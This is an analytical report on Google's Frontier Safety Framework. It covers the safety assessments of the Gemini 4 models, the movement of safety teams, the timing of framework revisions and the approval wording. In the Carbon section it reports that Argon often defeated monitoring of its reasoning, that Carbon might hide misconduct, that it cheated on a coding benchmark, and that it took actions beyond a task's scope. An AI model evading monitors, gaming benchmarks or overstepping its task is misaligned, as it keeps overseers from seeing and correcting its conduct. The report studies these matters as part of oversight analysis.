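Google wrote that "we evaluated" Argon, where "we" could mean King's team in Global Affairs, the researchers in Google DeepMind, or both. The headings on the frontier safety assessments separate Google's own tests from independent outside testing, but do not name any internal team. Each of the three misuse domains has a section on outside testing, but the assessment against the loss-of-control thresholds does not. The tests that probably stayed with Google DeepMind may therefore also have had the least outside checking.

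The report therefore can't show whether the transfer changed the testing. Google had said by early August that it was already training Gemini 4, so some of the planning and early testing of Argon probably took place before the responsibility team moved. Argon was also an unusually important launch under close government attention, so Google had strong reasons to give the testers what they needed. A routine update to a cheaper model next year would be a better test of the new arrangement.

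Mowshowitz wrote that AI companies increasingly run a range of tests and then judge the results as a whole. He thought this works in a company with a strong safety culture but "utterly fails" if those in charge only want to look safe. He considered the main AI companies' practical decisions reasonable so far, but complained that Google gave many scores without explaining what they meant and sometimes compared Argon with whichever older model made it look better. If the verdict depends more on judgment than on a passing score, it matters more who makes that judgment and whom they work for.

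### Gemini 4 Carbon

Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, about two weeks after Argon's wide release, and again gave a small group of cyber defenders access first. By 11 November, subscribers to Google's most expensive consumer plan and paying developers could use the model, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers*.

Version 3.1 treats a new frontier model more strictly than an improved version of an old one, which may need only a light check. Pichai introduced Carbon as "our next frontier model" in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's new AI model*, so the stricter rule should apply. California's SB 53 would then also require Google to publish a summary of its risk assessments.

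Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reported many test results for Carbon, but none for a CCL or TCL. Carbon scored 54.8% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4%. Google tested Carbon without guardrails, so the scores reflect the kind of unprotected ability that a CCL describes. Google could not rule out that Argon was approaching the cyber CCL, so it could hardly have ruled this out for Carbon, which it says is better at finding flaws and judging whether attackers could exploit them.

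Carbon's safeguards build on Argon's, and Google reported better behavior. During coding work with Google's own teams, alerts about serious conduct that went against instructions fell by almost 80%. Argon could often defeat monitoring of its reasoning, so the drop could mean either that Carbon misbehaves less or that it hides misconduct better. To tell which, Google would need evidence that doesn't depend on the monitor, such as inspections of finished code. Some of its other results are of that kind. On a coding benchmark, Carbon's rate of successful cheating fell to zero, and in other tests its actions beyond the scope of a task fell by 26%.

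When Carbon reached subscribers, Kavukcuoglu wrote that Google's researchers and models were "working hand in hand to advance capabilities faster". This is consistent with the Argon finding of no significant overall acceleration, because a model can help without changing the overall pace much. But if the help becomes substantial, the acceleration CCL will apply, along with its stricter rules on security and internal use.

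### Leadership and rules in December 2026

Google does not appear to have publicly announced new heads for its safety groups since August. The table gives the latest evidence for each post.

| Work | Person | Latest public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind as a whole | Koray Kavukcuoglu | Took over on 5 August 2026 and still held the title in November |
| AI safety and alignment, including AGI safety | Anca Dragan | Signed Google's post on Argon's safety in October 2026; the announcement of version 3.0 gave her this role in September 2025 |
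| Responsibility | Helen King | Led the team when Google announced its transfer in August 2026 |
| Security and privacy | John "Four" Flynn | Held the post in September 2025 |
| AGI Safety Council | Shane Legg | Led it before the changes of summer 2026 |

Only the first row is firm. Dragan very probably still leads AI safety, since she was one of the two people who presented Argon's safety work to the public. Her co-author was Raluca Ada Popa, a computer security researcher. Popa may have signed because she has taken over some of Flynn's work, or only because she worked on Argon.

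Before the summer, King co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviewed the safety case for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in 2025. If she is still co-chair, one of the council's two leaders now works outside the unit whose models it reviews; otherwise, the responsibility team has lost its most direct say over releases.

Version 3.1 appears to be still in force. Google DeepMind listed it as the latest version in July, Rijo described it as current on 23 September, and there is no sign of a successor as of 4 December. Version 3.1 is the only version of the framework that Google published without a press release, so a small revision could go unnoticed for a while. SB 53 requires Google to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days, which limits how long that could last. The law also requires a review at least once a year, so the next is due by April 2027.

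## Comparing dates, signatories and governance clauses

Between April 2023 and September 2026, Google published four versions of the Frontier Safety Framework and made nine changes to its safety and responsibility groups or their parent unit. Two of the nine changes, the moves of the Gemini app and the developer tools into Google DeepMind, did not move any safety group. The table below includes them because they gave Google DeepMind products to launch, but a strict count would leave them out.

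| Date | Change or version | Kind of change | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April 2023 | Google merges Google Brain and DeepMind | Structural | 393 days before 1.0 |
| December 2023 | Geoffrey Irving, head of the Scalable Alignment Team, leaves | Leadership | About 150 days before 1.0 |
| January 2024 | Google breaks up the Responsible Innovation team, and its head leaves | Both | About 120 days before 1.0 |
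| 21 February 2024 | The AI Safety and Alignment organization becomes public, with Anca Dragan as head | Both | 86 days before 1.0 |
| 18 April 2024 | The Responsible AI teams move into Google DeepMind | Structural | 29 days before 1.0 |
| 17 May 2024 | Version 1.0 | | 29 days after the last change |
| 17 October 2024 | The Gemini app team joins Google DeepMind | Around the safety groups | 110 days before 2.0 |
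| 9 January 2025 | Google AI Studio and the developer API join Google DeepMind | Around the safety groups | 26 days before 2.0 |
| 4 February 2025 | Version 2.0 | | 26 days after the last change |
| 22 September 2025 | Version 3.0 | | 256 days after the last change |
| 17 April 2026 | Version 3.1 | | 463 days after the last change |
| 5 August 2026 | Koray Kavukcuoglu takes over from Demis Hassabis | Leadership | 110 days after 3.1 |
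| Early September 2026 | The AI responsibility team moves to Global Affairs | Structural | About 140 days after 3.1 |

The framework's version dates come from the change log in version 3.1. Some of the other dates are less precise. TechCrunch reported Dragan's organization on 21 February 2024, but Google may have set it up weeks earlier. Irving's departure and the breakup of Responsible Innovation are dated only to the month, and DIGITIMES gives "early September" for the last transfer.

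On the strict count, Google did not move or change the head of any safety group between 18 April 2024 and 5 August 2026, as far as the public record shows. It published all four versions of the framework in those 839 days, at intervals of 263, 230 and 207 days, while the reorganizations clustered in early 2024 and the summer of 2026. The revisions sped up slightly during the gap between reorganizations, which suggests that reorganizations did not prompt them.

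### How often a version follows a change by luck

To see how likely a version is to follow a reorganization by coincidence, take the 1,324 days from the merger to 4 December 2026 and mark every day that falls within 90 days after one of the nine changes. The marked days come to 596, or 45% of the total. (The count places the two changes dated only by month in the middle of the month, and the September transfer on the 1st. Moving Irving's departure to either end of December shifts the share by about one percentage point.)

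Versions 1.0 and 2.0 fall on marked days, and 3.0 and 3.1 do not. If each of the four had landed on a random day, the chance of at least two falling on marked days would be 1 − 0.55⁴ − 4 × 0.45 × 0.55³, or about 61%, so two out of four is about what chance would produce.

The result depends on the length of the window and on what counts as a change. Kavukcuoglu's appointment as chief AI architect in June 2025 is the hardest case. It is not among the nine because it did not change who headed Google DeepMind, but a reader could reasonably include it.

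| Changes counted | Window | Share of days inside | Versions inside | Chance of at least that many by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 90 days | 45% | 1.0 and 2.0 | 61% |
| All nine | 180 days | 66% | 1.0 and 2.0 | 88% |
| Seven, without the two product moves | 90 days | 32% | 1.0 | 78% |
| Seven, without the two product moves | 180 days | 46% | 1.0 | 91% |
| All nine, plus Kavukcuoglu's 2025 post | 90 days | 52% | 1.0 and 2.0 | 71% |
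| All nine, plus Kavukcuoglu's 2025 post | 180 days | 77% | 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 | 78% |

None of these rows suggests a link, but four versions are too few to rule one out. With nine changes and a 90-day window, luck would be an unlikely explanation only if all four versions fell within the window, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time. With a 180-day window, all four would fall within it by chance 19% of the time, so no possible outcome could have told us much.

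The test could also easily miss a real effect. If reorganizations made each version 75% likely to appear within 90 days of one, all four versions would do so only about a third of the time.

The random-day calculation also assumes that the versions' dates are independent of each other, but Google was never likely to publish two in the same month. An alternative is to keep the real gaps between the versions and shift all four dates together along the calendar, wrapping from the end back to the beginning. At least two versions fall within 90 days after one of the nine changes in 72% of the possible positions, but all four never do.

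The reorganizations closest in date to a new version of the framework are probably the least relevant to it, because the drafts were presumably nearly finished when the Responsible AI and AI Studio teams arrived. That leaves Dragan's appointment as a possible influence on version 1.0, and perhaps the Gemini app team's arrival for version 2.0. Who worked on each version is better evidence than the dates of whether either change mattered.

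### Who signed each version

Google published credits with the first two versions and none with the later ones, so the later names come only from the announcement.

| Version | Names on the announcement | People credited with leading the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Anca Dragan, Helen King, Allan Dafoe | Dafoe, King, Tom Lue, Nicklas Lundblad, Demis Hassabis, Dragan, Shane Legg |
| 2.0 | Credits at the end of the post, matching the framework's | Dafoe, Dragan, Andy Song, Hassabis, Four Flynn, Jennifer Beroshi, King, Lundblad, Lue |
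| 3.0 | Flynn, King, Dragan | None published |
| 3.1 | None of its own; Google added a note to the post for 3.0 | None published |

Dragan and King appear in every list of names compared. Six of the seven people who led version 1.0 also led version 2.0. The seventh, Legg, moved to the longer list of contributors. Across all roles, 26 of the 47 people credited in version 2.0 had also been credited in version 1.0. A fair number of specialists joined or left between the two versions.

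Dragan's case comes closest to suggesting that a reorganization shaped a version of the framework. She was new in her post and signed the announcement 86 days after her organization became public. But the work had begun before that, by October 2023.

Flynn is the other candidate. He ran security and privacy, and his name is absent from the credits of version 1.0 but appears among the leaders of version 2.0, the first version to recommend a security level for each Critical Capability Level (CCL). His appearance in the credits therefore coincides with a change in his own field. But Google had already promised in version 1.0 to develop plans matching each CCL to a level of security, and it may have brought him in because the next version needed a security specialist. It is also unclear when he took the post, so his appearance in the credits may not mark a leadership change.

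By the same reasoning, the disappearance of Dafoe's name from the announcement of version 3.0 means little. He had led governance work and was still among the leaders of version 2.0. The three people who signed the blog post were not necessarily the only ones who did the work.

The credits also bear on the transfer of King's team in 2026. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, is among the contributors to both of the first two versions, so Global Affairs had some part in the framework more than two years before it took over the people who run many of the framework's tests. The credits don't show how large that part was, and a contributor might only have commented on a draft. Still, policy staff already had a say over the safety rules, so the fear that they would now gain one is partly out of date, and the newer worry is about their authority over the testers.

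Since version 3.0, outsiders have had no way to check whether new people drafted the rules. Google DeepMind had twice published a list of drafters, which takes almost no effort. It may have stopped because the framework was becoming a document with legal consequences, and companies don't usually put individual names on those.

### Who approves what

Of everything in the framework, a reorganization would be most likely to change the wording on approval, since moving people changes who is available to decide. Three decisions are worth comparing across versions: the response when a model passes an alert threshold, the release of a model that has reached a CCL, and the review of the framework itself.

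| Version | Response to an alert | Release at a CCL | Review of the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | No approving body | No approving body | Periodic, by nobody named |
| 2.0 | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies such as" three named councils | "The appropriate corporate governance body" | Periodic; the AGI Safety Council also reviews how Google implements it |
| 3.0 | No approving body | "The appropriate governance function" | "The appropriate corporate governance bodies" |
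| 3.1 | No approving body | Same wording, now also for models at a Tracked Capability Level (TCL) | Same wording |

The first column includes a loosened commitment. In version 2.0, Google wrote that governance bodies would review and approve the response plan whenever a model reached an alert threshold. Google dropped that sentence from version 3.0 without replacing it. The "appropriate governance function" approves safety cases, which come later and only if a model reaches a CCL.

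Suppose Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, passes the alert threshold for cyber attacks. Under version 2.0, the response plan would go to a body such as the Responsibility and Safety Council. Under version 3.1, specialists assess Heron and write the plan, which may consist of moving the alert threshold, and the text does not require anybody above them to agree. Google no longer promises to send such plans to a council, though it may well still do so, since it describes a system of reviews and escalation.

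No recorded reorganization explains this change. Version 3.0 came during the longest period without one, and King, Dragan and Hassabis were all still in place. A more ordinary explanation is that Google reorganizes often, and a framework that names no councils doesn't need correcting when the company renames or merges them.

If version 3.1 named the Responsibility and Safety Council as the body that approves releases, replacing that council would probably require Google to change the text and, under California's SB 53, explain why. The framework instead refers five times to "the appropriate governance function", so a reorganization can now change which committee approves releases and accepts severe risks without any change to the text.

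Version 3.1 has a three-sentence section on governance. It describes a "well-established and comprehensive" internal structure, with responsibilities "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization" and with legal, compliance and safety reviews. GovAI's review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section thin. The section does not explain who makes which decisions, who can block a release, or how internal disagreements are escalated and resolved.

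That criticism is fair, and the transfer of King's team made it more pressing. A team in Global Affairs and a team in Google DeepMind can now reach different conclusions about the same model, and the nearest executive with authority over both is presumably Sundar Pichai or someone very close to him. The published rules should specify who settles such disagreements.

The wording of that section probably comes from outside the company. METR (2025) published a template, last updated on 13 August 2025, for frameworks under the European code of practice. It has a part called "Risk responsibility" that begins with "Defining responsibilities". Version 3.1's claim that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated" seems written to fit a heading like that. California's law also requires a description of internal governance. A company that must describe its governance has an incentive to say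 that it exists, but less incentive to describe it in enough detail that someone could catch the company breaking its own procedure.

The reviewer notes that version 3.1 refers to "Google" where earlier versions had referred to "Google DeepMind". The change seems to have started earlier, since version 3.0 does not name the division either, but in version 3.1 Google also added its own name to a sentence about enabling AI innovation. SB 53 places its duties on the developer, which is a simpler reason for the company to use its own name than preparation for the later transfer. Company-wide rules can be carried out from any part of Google, including Global Affairs, but it would be a stretch to link the edit to a move that came more than four months later.

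Under one clause of the framework, a reorganization could lead to a revision. Since version 3.0, Google has promised an early review if it has "reasonable grounds" to believe that the framework's adequacy, or its own adherence to it, "has been materially undermined". Moving about 90 of the people who assess Gemini's risks could be such a ground if the testing suffered. But Google would judge whether it had, and it has promised only a review, so it could conclude that nothing was wrong and publish nothing.

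### What insiders have said

Several people who worked on the framework have spoken publicly about it, and none of them has said that a reorganization shaped a draft.

In the announcement of version 1.0, Dragan and colleagues said the Frontier Safety Team's job was to advance the science of assessing severe risks and to "refine our Framework based on our improved knowledge". This is the closest the record comes to linking Google DeepMind's organizational structure to the framework's text. Google had given one team continuing responsibility for revising the rules, and that team was in the organization Dragan had just taken over. That helps explain why revisions came every seven to nine months, but not what they contained or why each came when it did.

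Google DeepMind's announcement attributed version 2.0 to work with outside experts and to experience applying the framework to models such as Gemini 2.0. Lue gave Semafor a technical reason, the growing ability of models at test time. He helped lead the work and was in a position to know, but he had no obvious reason to mention a reorganization in a launch-day interview, even if one had mattered.

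Flynn and colleagues did not mention a reorganization in announcing versions 3.0 and 3.1 either.

Zach Stein-Perlman, an outsider, wrote in *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* that he had heard the safety team had better and more detailed plans than version 1.0 contained. He wondered whether Google had rushed the document out before the Seoul summit, and hoped that the rest was delayed for polishing, not because the plans were being weakened to get DeepMind's leaders to approve them. This is hearsay and speculation, but if true, it would suggest that who leads the organization matters a good deal to what the framework says, even without a reorganization.

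Official posts are a poor source for the internal causes of policy changes. Companies give technical and public-spirited reasons for their policies and rarely mention, for example, that a new vice-president wanted a section rewritten. An interview with a drafter, or testimony in a dispute, could still reveal such a cause.

### Summits, laws and model launches

External events are better explanations for the Frontier Safety Framework than reorganizations are, because some of them came with deadlines and required specific content. Their timing alone is no stronger as evidence than the timing of the reorganizations, since summits, new laws and Gemini releases were so frequent in these years that almost any date is close to one of them.

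| Version | Outside event | Timing | Match with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | AI summit in Seoul | Companies signed its commitments 4 days after publication | Weak; Google had promised more at Seoul than the framework contained |
| 2.0 | Paris summit, the deadline set at Seoul | About a week after publication | Good on internal accountability, poor on defining intolerable risk |
| 3.0 | The European code of practice | Google signed in the summer before publication | Close, including the order of the steps in assessing risk |
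| 3.0 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which might have reached the CBRN threshold | 52 days before publication | Partial |
| 3.1 | California's SB 53 | In force 106 days before publication | Close in several passages, but not on outside assessors |

The summits explain when the first two versions were published better than they explain what the versions contain. For example, the safety team had already planned the main additions in version 2.0, and companies tend to time the publication of work they already have to deadlines.

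The European code also explains some of the content of version 3.0. METR's template, last updated 40 days before version 3.0 came out, has the headings "Risk identification", "Risk analysis" and "Risk acceptance determination". Version 3.0 divides Google's process into "Identification", "Analysis" and "Acceptance determination and mitigations". Both presumably drew on the code, and Google may not have used the template. Either way, the section's structure came more from the code than from any reorganization at Google.

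The law is a weaker explanation for version 3.1, since Google had already been subject to SB 53 for more than three months when it published that version. If version 3.0 had been plainly inadequate, a careful company would have replaced it before 1 January. The reviewer thinks the clearer risk process makes it easier to see how Google meets some of its regulatory duties, which is consistent with a revision made to tidy up compliance after the rules took effect. The reviewer presumes that the machine learning and misalignment domains were merged because they involve similar threats and need similar safeguards. There is no sign of a team merger in those months that could explain the change instead.

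If the framework is working, model launches should be the main prompt for revisions, because a model close to a threshold shows which rules don't work. Google credited its work on Gemini 2.0 with helping to shape version 2.0, and its trouble testing Gemini 2.5 probably influenced version 3.0. But launches have not reliably led to revisions. Google appears to have published none since Gemini 4 Argon, and none in the 121 days between the change of leadership and 4 December.
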